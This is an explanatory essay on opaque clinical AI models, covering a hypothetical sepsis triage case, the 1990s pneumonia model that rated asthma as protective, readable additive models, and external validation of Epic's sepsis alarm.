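# Opaque AI in clinical decisions, and whether explaining or editing the model helps

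## What is hidden when AI takes part in a clinical decision

Clinical AI models take patient data, such as vital signs, blood results or an X-ray, and return a risk score, a diagnosis or a suggested treatment. Developers usually build these models by machine learning, in which a program adjusts many numbers until the outputs fit what happened to past patients. Hospitals already use them widely. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that 66% of the 2,203 hospitals it covers used predictive AI in 2025.

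A model is opaque to someone who relies on its output and cannot find out why the model produced it. Opacity depends on the person as well as the model, since an engineer may be able to trace a score that a nurse has to accept without knowing the reason for it. Researchers have proposed adding an explanation to the output, or letting clinicians guide, correct or edit the model. Neither remedy has won general agreement, and some writers doubt that opacity needs one. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus, and no movement towards one over the six years the papers span.

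### A low score in the emergency department

*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) presents a hypothetical case based on the documented weaknesses of models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department feeling unwell, lethargic and mildly confused. Her vital signs are borderline. A triage model trained on past health records classes her as low risk, and staff put off senior review to see patients with higher scores first. Several hours later she goes into septic shock. Reviewers then discover that she takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, so she never had the fast pulse that the model weights heavily. They cannot tell why her confusion counted for so little, and the vendor will not disclose how the model weighs its inputs.

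While there was still time to act, the doctor at triage had no means of learning:

- which of the woman's signs pulled the score down, and by how much
- whether her medication entered the calculation at all
- how often the model misses sepsis in people on beta-blockers
- whether the developers had tested it on patients like her, or in a hospital like this one
- who chose the score below which a patient waits, and on what grounds.

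The patient was in a worse position because she may not have known that a model had ranked her. If she did not know, she could hardly ask whether the ranking was correct. Her doctors could later tell her what had happened to her, but not how the model had produced her score.

### Four sources of opacity

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, give three reasons why a system can be opaque: its size or complexity, deliberate concealment, and the user's lack of technical knowledge. Missing information about the training data is a fourth. All four could apply at once in the sepsis case, and explaining or editing the model addresses some of them better than others.

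Complexity is the source of opacity that explanation methods try to address. A diagnostic model may contain millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Hatherley and colleagues point out that this is far more than human short-term memory can hold. Such a model can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. Blackman and Veerapen observe that an engineer could write out every step of the calculation and the result would still be unintelligible. An explanation shortens the calculation into something a person can read, but it leaves things out. An edit can also help, but only if someone can locate the part that needs changing.

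Vendors choose to keep their models secret for commercial reasons, and a contract or a law could end that secrecy. It affects many hospitals, because most buy at least some of their models. Among US hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from the developer of their electronic record system, 68% had models from other outside companies, and 55% had built some themselves. Some explanation methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they can partly work around secrecy if the vendor lets someone run the model many times on altered data. Editing requires access to the model itself, so a hospital without that access has to ask the vendor to make the change.

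Lack of training is common among both clinicians and patients. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35 of 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians surveyed at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had never used AI in their clinical work. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13.4% of 13,806 patients surveyed at 74 hospitals in 43 countries had never heard of AI, and another 58.6% reported little knowledge of it, such as one gets from a television documentary. An explanation helps untrained readers only if somebody has written it for them. Editing a model requires more training, because the person making the change has to foresee how it will affect other patients.

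Explaining or editing a model does little to address the fourth source of opacity, unknown training and test data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries for devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The summaries omitted the demographic make-up of the study population for 95.5% of devices and contained no assessment of bias for 91.3%. The FDA may have received more information than the summaries show, but doctors cannot consult its files. Summaries for more recent devices are somewhat more complete. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024 and reports that 15.5% of summaries gave race or ethnicity and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for accuracy.

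An explanation of one woman's score cannot reveal who was in the training set. At best it shows something odd that prompts someone to ask. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* lists what clinicians need to know about a model, including its intended use, the setting in which it was trained, its performance in subgroups and its known failures. Documentation provides this information. The paper adds that a heat map (an image coloured to mark the regions said to have influenced the output) is not enough on its own. Editing the model can repair one effect of poor data once somebody has noticed it, but leaves the unnoticed effects in place.

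Even if the training data were fully disclosed, nobody could work out in practice what model it would yield, because learning algorithms are sensitive to tiny changes in the data, even to the order of the examples. Hatherley and colleagues call this "training opacity". They use "inference opacity" for the inability to see why a finished model turns a particular input into a particular output. Most methods for explaining clinical models deal with inference opacity.

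Hospitals can make up for some of what vendors leave out by testing models on their own patients, and many do. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, among hospitals using such models, 70.7% evaluated all or most of them for accuracy and 56.9% for bias. At the other hospitals, a clinician who asked how well a model works there might find that nobody knew.

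### What opacity costs clinicians

The triage doctor must decide whether to accept the model's score, which ranks her confused patient low. If she knew that a normal pulse had lowered the score, the beta-blocker on the drug chart would give her a reason to discount it. Without knowing this, she cannot tell whether her judgement or the model's rests on a mistake. Hatherley and colleagues, following Maya Krishnan, call this the reconciliation problem. They describe two other problems for a clinician who cannot follow a model's reasoning. She may lack justification for accepting the output, and she cannot detect whether bias or a spurious pattern has corrupted it.

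Clinicians' answers partly fit this pattern. In the Emory survey, 75% would trust AI for a stable patient on the ward, but only 47% would for a deteriorating one. The figures were 44% each for critically ill patients and for emergency patients whose problem nobody has yet identified, like the woman with sepsis. This is weak evidence of what clinicians do at the bedside, because the respondents were volunteers at one health system answering about hypothetical patients, and several of the researchers also work on a trial of an AI alert.

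The same survey shows a problem with using explanations to raise trust. Of the 57 respondents, 45 agreed that understanding an output makes them trust it more, 45 agreed that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk, and only 27 agreed that AI gives reliable insights. If an explanation raises trust in wrong scores as much as in right ones, it produces deference, which means following the model's advice whether it is right or wrong. Psychologists also call this automation bias.

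Blackman and Veerapen think that critics overstate the problem of conflicting judgements. They argue that a clinician should treat a score like a practice guideline, as one part of the whole clinical picture, and that about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. Some participants in the focus groups for *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* said that clinicians cannot always explain their own decisions either, and that a highly accurate output without an explanation may at times be preferable. The guideline comparison has a weakness, because a guideline states the conditions under which it applies, so a doctor can see when her patient falls outside them. The triage doctor could not see that the patient fell outside the conditions under which the score applied.

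Opaque AI also makes a clinical decision harder to justify. Some writers hold that evidence that the system performs well is all the justification a clinician needs, but that position is harder to maintain after a patient has been harmed. In the UK interviews for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a doctor who personally signs the treatment orders asked of wrong AI advice, "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" A psychiatrist quoted in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* compared each AI-assisted decision to "standing on sand". The psychiatrist expected to be liable as the clinician of record, but found no answer in Jordanian law about the liability of the hospital or the software company.

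Ibrahim and Hudson connect this to the UK's Duty of Candour, which obliges healthcare providers to tell patients truthfully what happened after a safety incident. They define a meaningful explanation as one that gives the main clinical features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the model's known limits or error rates for similar patients. This does not require doctors to decipher a neural network. They argue that opacity differs from ordinary medical uncertainty, where colleagues can still question the people who made the decision and reconstruct their reasoning. An opaque model can make that impossible by design. They conclude that the case against opaque systems grows with the clinical risk, so a tool that predicts missed appointments needs little explanation compared with a triage tool.

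Blackman and Veerapen reply that blame depends on whether the clinician decided in a reasonable way, and that good decisions sometimes end badly. Some papers in their review add that a court would want validation records and testing data more than a generated explanation. This seems to me a better answer about liability than about candour.

 The woman with septic shock may have no claim against anyone and still want to know why she waited.

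### What opacity costs patients

The harm to patients is most disputed when it concerns consent. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) discusses an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks removing both breasts first among treatments for a woman with breast cancer. Her clinician can tell her the side effects and how accurate the system has been, but not why this operation ranks above less drastic ones. Holm allows that accuracy alone may justify relying on a model in some decisions, but decisions that patient and clinician are supposed to make together need more, because they have to deliberate over reasons that both can consider.

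Blackman and Veerapen object that consent has never required an account of mechanisms. Doctors prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works, and patients agree to treatment for diseases of unknown cause. They also argue that a clinician who has other relevant knowledge can use it to explain the model's recommendation, while one who has none could not assess the model's explanation anyway. The first part of this argument holds only when the clinician's other knowledge supports the recommendation. If the model recommends a larger operation and the surgeon's own judgement favours a smaller one, she cannot use that judgement to explain the recommendation to the patient.

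Patients' stated wishes depend heavily on how researchers ask. Busch and colleagues offered a choice between a highly accurate AI with a comprehensible decision path and a more accurate one without, and 70.2% chose the comprehensible one. The question didn't specify how much accuracy would be lost, and the respondents were a convenience sample from 2023. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes two studies with similarly contrasting results. In a dermatology survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues, respondents gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%). When van der Veer and colleagues made members of UK citizens' juries choose between the two for health care, 86–92% preferred accuracy. Patients probably want both, but are more willing to give up explanation when keeping it would mean more errors.

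To take part in a decision or contest it, a patient must know that a model was involved. Clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a study of software that reads electrocardiograms, mostly said that patients neither see the recording nor help to interpret it. Some felt a duty to tell patients about the algorithm, but one had found that explaining things usually made patients more anxious. Blackman and Veerapen argue that patients can still contest a decision because the clinician makes it and can hear an appeal. Of the patients who answered Busch and colleagues' question, 72.9% wanted AI and physicians to diagnose together, with the physician deciding. In the triage case, however, the model had already determined how soon a senior doctor would see the woman. Some places grant a limited legal right to an explanation.

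Some value judgements are also hidden from patients. Holm argues that a statistical output cannot settle what to do, because the answer depends on what the patient cares about. Yet a hospital builds one such judgement into the system when it picks a threshold, the score above which the model raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. Patients disagree about this trade-off, so any single threshold goes against the preference of a large group. In the multinational survey, 46.5% of patients preferred an AI that misses almost no diagnosis but often gives false alarms, 36.3% preferred the reverse, and 17.2% wanted the two errors to be about equally common.

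### What a threshold does to the counts

An invented example shows the trade. Suppose that a model scores 1,000 emergency patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| No alarm | 10 | 830 | 840 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the alarm catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 40 of 160, or 25%. If the hospital raises the threshold, the model's scores stay the same, but the alarm might catch only 30 patients with sepsis and sound for 30 without it. Positive predictive value would then double to 50%, and sensitivity would fall to 60%. Staff would face 90 fewer false alarms, but the alarm would miss ten more patients with sepsis.

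The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks patients, without reference to any threshold. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it, and 0.5 is chance. The example contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the patient with sepsis scores higher in 42,750 of them, leaving ties aside. A ward cannot work out from the AUC alone how many false alarms to expect, because that number depends on the alarm threshold and on how common the disease is. If only 25 of the 1,000 patients developed sepsis, and the alarm still caught 80% of them and sounded for the same proportion of the other patients as before, about 14% of alarms would be correct instead of 25%.

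### Explanation and correction applied to one patient

A post-hoc explanation uses a second method to explain a model's output after the fact, without changing the model. One widely used method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the patient's features. Suppose the average predicted risk in the department is 6% and the woman's is 2%. SHAP might assign −5 percentage points to her pulse, +0.5 to her confusion and +0.5 to her temperature, which add up to the difference of −4. The doctor could then connect the pulse with the beta-blocker. But the explanation is an approximation, and Ibrahim and Hudson warn that such methods can be unstable or misrepresent the model.

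An interpretable model is one whose own calculation a person can read and check. For the same woman, it might be a list of points for signs such as confusion and a fast pulse. Without needing a second method to explain the calculation, the doctor could see that a normal pulse earns no points and that medication isn't on the list. Blackman and Veerapen argue that requiring a model to be interpretable can never raise the best attainable performance, since interpretable models are a subset of all possible models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whose view appears in their review, denies that opaque deep-learning models necessarily predict better. In her view, many of them fit the quirks of benchmark data, and a constrained model may predict better on other data. The two claims are compatible because Rudin is discussing the models developers actually produce rather than the best model that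 could exist.

An intervention corrects one intermediate value for one patient and leaves the model unchanged. It requires a model that exposes such values. A concept bottleneck model exposes them because it first predicts named clinical findings and then computes its answer from those findings alone. If one finding were "heart under strain" and the model had marked it absent, the doctor could mark it present and see the predicted risk rise. The model would still make the same error for the next patient on a beta-blocker.

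Model editing is a lasting change that a person makes to a trained model so that it assesses later patients differently. Here clinicians might edit the model so that a normal pulse no longer lowers the risk score of anyone taking a beta-blocker. That would protect patients whose doctors never notice the problem, but a badly judged edit would harm patients without their doctors noticing. Overriding the score is neither an intervention nor an edit, because it changes what happens to the woman but nothing inside the model. None of these measures would change the threshold, which the hospital sets separately.

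### How to tell whether a remedy has worked

An explanation should first of all be faithful, meaning it describes what actually produced the output. Investigators can test this by changing the feature cited in the explanation and checking whether the score changes as expected. After an edit or intervention, they can check whether the model's calculation changed as intended and what else changed.

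An accurate explanation of a model's reasoning may still not help anyone catch its errors. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare how people perform with and without the explanation, both when the model is wrong and when it is right. If they tested only cases where the model is right, people who simply deferred to it would seem to have good judgement.

Someone must also be able to act on what they learn. The triage doctor who learns about the pulse can call a senior colleague. A patient who receives the same chart a month later can do little with it. A clinician who finds a fault that only the vendor can repair depends on the vendor being willing to do so.

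There is little evidence on whether medical AI of any kind improves patient outcomes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 34 of these FDA-cleared devices had registered trials. Most of those trials took place at single academic centres or in well-funded health systems, so the devices' performance in community hospitals and rural clinics is largely unknown.

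## The pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective

In the 1990s a group at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to cut the cost of treating pneumonia by working out which patients doctors could safely send home. The group trained several kinds of model on past patients' records to predict the risk of death from the findings at admission. Doctors would consult a model when they were unsure about a patient. High-risk patients would be admitted to hospital, and low-risk patients would go home with antibiotics. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues wanted a model simple enough to work out on a piece of paper (*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, 1995).

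Neural networks, which pass the findings through layers of adjustable weights, predicted best. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the networks' AUC on one dataset was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies each finding by a weight and adds up the results. On a second dataset, the networks' AUC was only about 0.02 higher. The group still judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

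### The asthma rule

One of the other methods produced if-then rules that anyone could read. A typical rule put patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood at low risk. Another put pneumonia patients with a history of asthma at lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that nobody needed medical training to question this rule. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but those the team asked thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma tend to notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care. Because this treatment worked so well, they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

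The explanation is plausible, but the doctors inferred it, since none of the findings given to the models recorded intensive care. The published story is also a recollection. The project's 1995 and 1997 papers give other rules as examples, but not this one.

A correct prediction of who survived in hospital could still lead to a bad admission decision. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to admit might have sent people with asthma home, away from the treatment that kept their death rate low. This could happen because Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) explicitly assumed, in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, that a patient very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They needed this assumption because their data covered only patients admitted to hospital. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital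 would have produced better data, but the researchers considered such a trial unethical.

### Why the team kept the network from patients

The team assumed, without proof, that the network had learned the asthma pattern, because it was trained on the same kind of data. They also knew of ways to repair that fault. Caruana and colleagues mention retraining the network without the asthma patients, removing asthma from the inputs, or relabelling those patients as deaths. The team rejected the network because they could not tell what else was wrong with it. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get aggressive treatment, and the network might then have rated pregnancy as protective without anyone noticing.

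Someone who suspects a particular fault can test an opaque model for it. For example, they can switch the asthma input from "no" to "yes" and see how the predicted risk changes, but they have to think of asthma first. In the logistic regression model, which had the same fault, the team could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

The case for using the network anyway was that better predictions might spare many people a hospital stay. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) tested a network on 686 patients. The network predicted "dire outcomes", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication or admission to intensive care for certain emergencies. At the threshold the researchers examined, it would have sent 394 patients home, whereas doctors had sent home 280. Five patients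 in each group had a dire outcome (1.3% and 1.8%, respectively). The researchers estimated that using the network in US emergency departments could save about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars.

That estimate depends on the assumption that fails for asthma. Of the 394 patients, 132 had been in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. Cooper and colleagues called the analysis preliminary and said an experiment would have to confirm it. They also cite a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which showing clinicians a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. The trial supports giving doctors a prediction, but it did not compare readable models with opaque ones.

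### A readable model of the same patients

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to the second dataset. It holds 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, with 46 features for each, and 10.86% of them died. This time the researchers trained a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and then added terms for pairs of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

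Here p is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a baseline shared by everyone. Each f with one index is a shape function, a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The last sum covers pairs of features that act together. For example, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients, and separate terms for age and cancer could not express that. The final model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which made 56 terms in all.

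The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Random forests and LogitBoost, the opaque methods in the comparison, each combine many decision trees.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
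| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The table does not include a neural network, so it does not directly test Caruana's later statement that the GAM matches the 1990s networks. The statement is still reasonable, because if those networks led logistic regression by about 0.02, their AUC would have been around 0.863, slightly above the best GAM.

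The GAM also had an asthma term that lowered the predicted risk. The researchers could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, and physicians later edited the model with a tool called GAM Changer. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause as for asthma, earlier and more aggressive care, but left the question to further investigation. Caruana later named heart disease as another example. The rule learner of the 1990s had not revealed the problems with chest pain and heart disease, so the worry about unknown faults had some basis.

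The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which led the researchers to discover that no patients had a recorded rate in that range. The database had entered zero for every normal or missing value, so 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero.

### What a term of −0.3 does to the risk

The terms of a GAM add up on a scale called log odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. For the average risk of 10.86%, the odds of death are 0.1086 / 0.8914, or about 0.122, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that, −2.105. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns a total score s back into a probability.

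Suppose a patient has the average risk before the model accounts for asthma, and the asthma term is −0.3 (an invented value). The score falls to −2.405, a risk of 8.3%. If an editor changes the term to +0.3, the score becomes −1.805, a risk of 14.1%.

The difference matters most for patients close to the admission threshold. The pneumonia specialist among Cooper and colleagues thought thresholds between 1% and 5% were relevant to choosing between home and hospital care, although he was considering dire outcomes rather than deaths alone. Suppose a hospital admits everyone with a predicted risk above 5%, and a patient's other features give a risk of 6%. An asthma term of −0.3 lowers the predicted risk to 4.5%, so the patient goes home, while a term of +0.3 raises it to 7.9%, so the patient is admitted.

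### What reading the model could not settle

People became suspicious of the rule just by reading it. To decide that it was a fault, the team needed doctors who knew how hospitals had treated people with asthma, and had to consider what the model was for. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want to keep the asthma term, because those patients did die less often under the care they received. The term is dangerous only when the prediction helps decide who gets that care.

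The asthma rule was also easy to question because it linked asthma to a lower risk of death, when doctors would expect a higher one. Being able to read a model gives little protection against errors that look medically plausible. Suppose intensive treatment had prevented half of the deaths from some other condition, so that the condition raised the risk only slightly in the data. A doctor would see that the model raised the risk, as expected, and probably move on, even though it badly understated the danger of sending those patients home.

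A curve also doesn't show what a disease does to the body. Caruana and colleagues warn that their model describes correlations, and that the remaining curves would change if someone added or removed features and retrained it. This is one reason to be careful about removing asthma from the data, since related features such as wheezing could pick up part of its effect. Deleting the asthma term after training leaves the other terms unchanged. In the slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana also shows that two GAMs with pair terms can have different curves but make identical predictions, because part of an effect can be in either a feature's own curve or a pair term. A doctor who reads only the age curve may therefore get different impressions from two models that make the same prediction for every patient.

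A model's size also limits how thoroughly experts can review it. An expert could go through all 56 terms in the pneumonia model, but the readmission model has more than 4,000. Caruana and colleagues suggest showing only the terms that matter most for a given patient. This helps with that patient, but a faulty term for a rare condition could go unread for years.

### Whether a readable model has to be less accurate

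Many researchers have assumed that accuracy and interpretability trade off against each other. In 2017, Caruana charted this trade-off, with neural networks and random forests at the accurate end and logistic regression and single decision trees at the interpretable end, then presented GAMs as a way around it. Rudin, as noted above, denies that opaque models necessarily predict better.

The pneumonia project is weaker evidence for the trade-off than the figures of 0.86 and 0.77 suggest. In the study they come from, the readable rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network's 0.863. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when Cooper and colleagues trained it on 800 patients, but only 0.774 when they used all 1,601. They suspected a problem with how they had chosen its variables, so much of the gap may reflect one badly built logistic regression. On the other dataset, the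 eight models that Cooper and colleagues tested in 1997 had error rates within one percentage point of each other, although one model had ten parameters and the neural network had about 600.

Recent comparisons of readable and opaque models on tabular data are mixed. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, a modern form of GAM, on 88,413 survey respondents. It scored 0.8430, while four opaque models, including a neural network and a large pretrained model for tables, scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. A second pretrained model, which used only a sample of the training data, scored about 0.004 lower than the boosting machine. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven benchmark tables using macro F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect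 model. Logistic regression came close to the best opaque model on some tables (0.701 against 0.716 on one) but scored far lower on others (0.358 against 0.974 on one, where a single decision tree reached 0.932). These results show that some readable models are too simple for some tables, but they don't show that all readable models are, because the comparison did not include a GAM.

Neither comparison covers images or free text. A GAM needs features that mean the same thing for every patient, as age and blood pressure do. A single pixel of a chest X-ray may show a rib in one patient and lung in the next, so a doctor could learn nothing from a curve for that pixel. The pneumonia model did use X-rays, but only after people had turned them into seven yes-or-no findings, such as fluid around the lung. Trained staff had also extracted findings from the written records. The GAM's near-equal accuracy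 came after this work, so it is poor evidence that a readable model could match an opaque one starting from the raw image or the doctor's notes.

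## The Epic sepsis alarm and the argument for testing instead of explaining

Epic Systems dominates the US market for electronic health records. Its chief executive has said the company's software serves 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). In 2018 Epic added the Epic Sepsis Model to that software to warn staff which hospital patients were likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

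The first version used demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures to score each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chose the score that would set off an alarm, and Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters.

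Epic's model was the same readable kind as the one the pneumonia team chose, so it was opaque mostly because Epic treated it as proprietary. Researchers objected that outsiders could not examine it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note that Epic's customers can get full details of how the company developed the newer version. A hospital's analysts can read those details, but patients and outside critics can't.

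Epic's internal documentation put the sepsis model's AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Hospitals had little to check that range against. STAT's *Breaking News* (2022) reports that the model went on sale without FDA review or third-party testing, and that no independent system tracked its performance across hospitals.

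### The test at Michigan Medicine

External validation tests a model on patients from places or times that its developers did not use. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model this way at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They compared its scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis in 2,552 of these hospitalisations, using either public-health surveillance criteria or diagnostic codes combined with signs of inflammation and organ failure.

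The AUC was 0.63. At Michigan's threshold of 6, the alarm went off in 18% of hospitalisations and caught 33% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Per 1,000 admissions, the study's counts come to:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alarm | 44 | 774 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

(Because of rounding, two totals are one higher than their parts.)

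Even the 22 correct alarms overstate the benefit, because clinicians had already treated most of those patients. In only about 5 of every 1,000 admissions, the model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to find one such case. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms but increased the number of missed cases beyond 44.

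Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from how each side defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the Michigan researchers, who said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to show when sepsis begins. A hospital can misread a correct accuracy figure if it does not know what the vendor counted as a case.

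### An alarm that followed the doctors

A later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found that the model performed poorly when tested only on scores from before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis. The study covered 77,582 hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, but 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the study also excluded scores from after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, all of which suggest that somebody already suspected sepsis. With those scores excluded, 5% of alarms were correct, about the same as picking patients at random, since 4.9% of them had sepsis.

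Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. The record already contains clues to the diagnosis, here the doctors' own orders, so a model that uses them seems accurate without adding new information. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, doctors placed such an order before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Early scores also use fewer test results, so leakage may not explain the whole drop in AUC. But the AUC dropped most (to 0.53) when the researchers used only scores from before the blood culture, a test for infection, and least (to 0.61) when they used only scores from before fluids.

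Other hospitals got different results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65, but chance explained almost none of the variation between hospitals. In one of those studies, which covered nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

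### What Epic changed

Epic told a trade publication that it began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022)). Version 2, released in 2022, uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. The new model also relies less on antibiotic orders, and Epic recommends training it on a hospital's own patients before use, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. Version 2 is therefore harder to read than version 1, even for someone with full access.

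Version 2 is also more accurate. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

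Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version of the Epic sepsis alarm at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts for almost six months without showing staff the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, tested the standard version at three hospitals near Boston that had not adapted it to their patients.

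| Study | Copy of version 2 | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alarms correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | adapted at each site | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | standard | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

These figures use each patient's highest score, so a patient counts once however often the alarm sounds, but staff have to deal with every alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and false alerts rose from 6 to about 24 for every true one. Many hospitals silence repeat alarms for some hours to spare staff. Simulating this lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones.

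Michigan also took part in the 2026 study. Based on its figures, version 2 would sound for about 188 of every 1,000 patients there and catch about 25 of the 41 with sepsis. Version 1 sounded for 181 of every 1,000 and caught 22 of the 66 with sepsis. Staff would therefore face about as many alarms as before, although the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable because the later study also included emergency visits and defined sepsis differently.

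Some of the leakage may remain. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model held up before treatment began, but its AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. These studies also count a patient as having Sepsis-3 only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics, so they leave out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, who are the people an alarm could help most.

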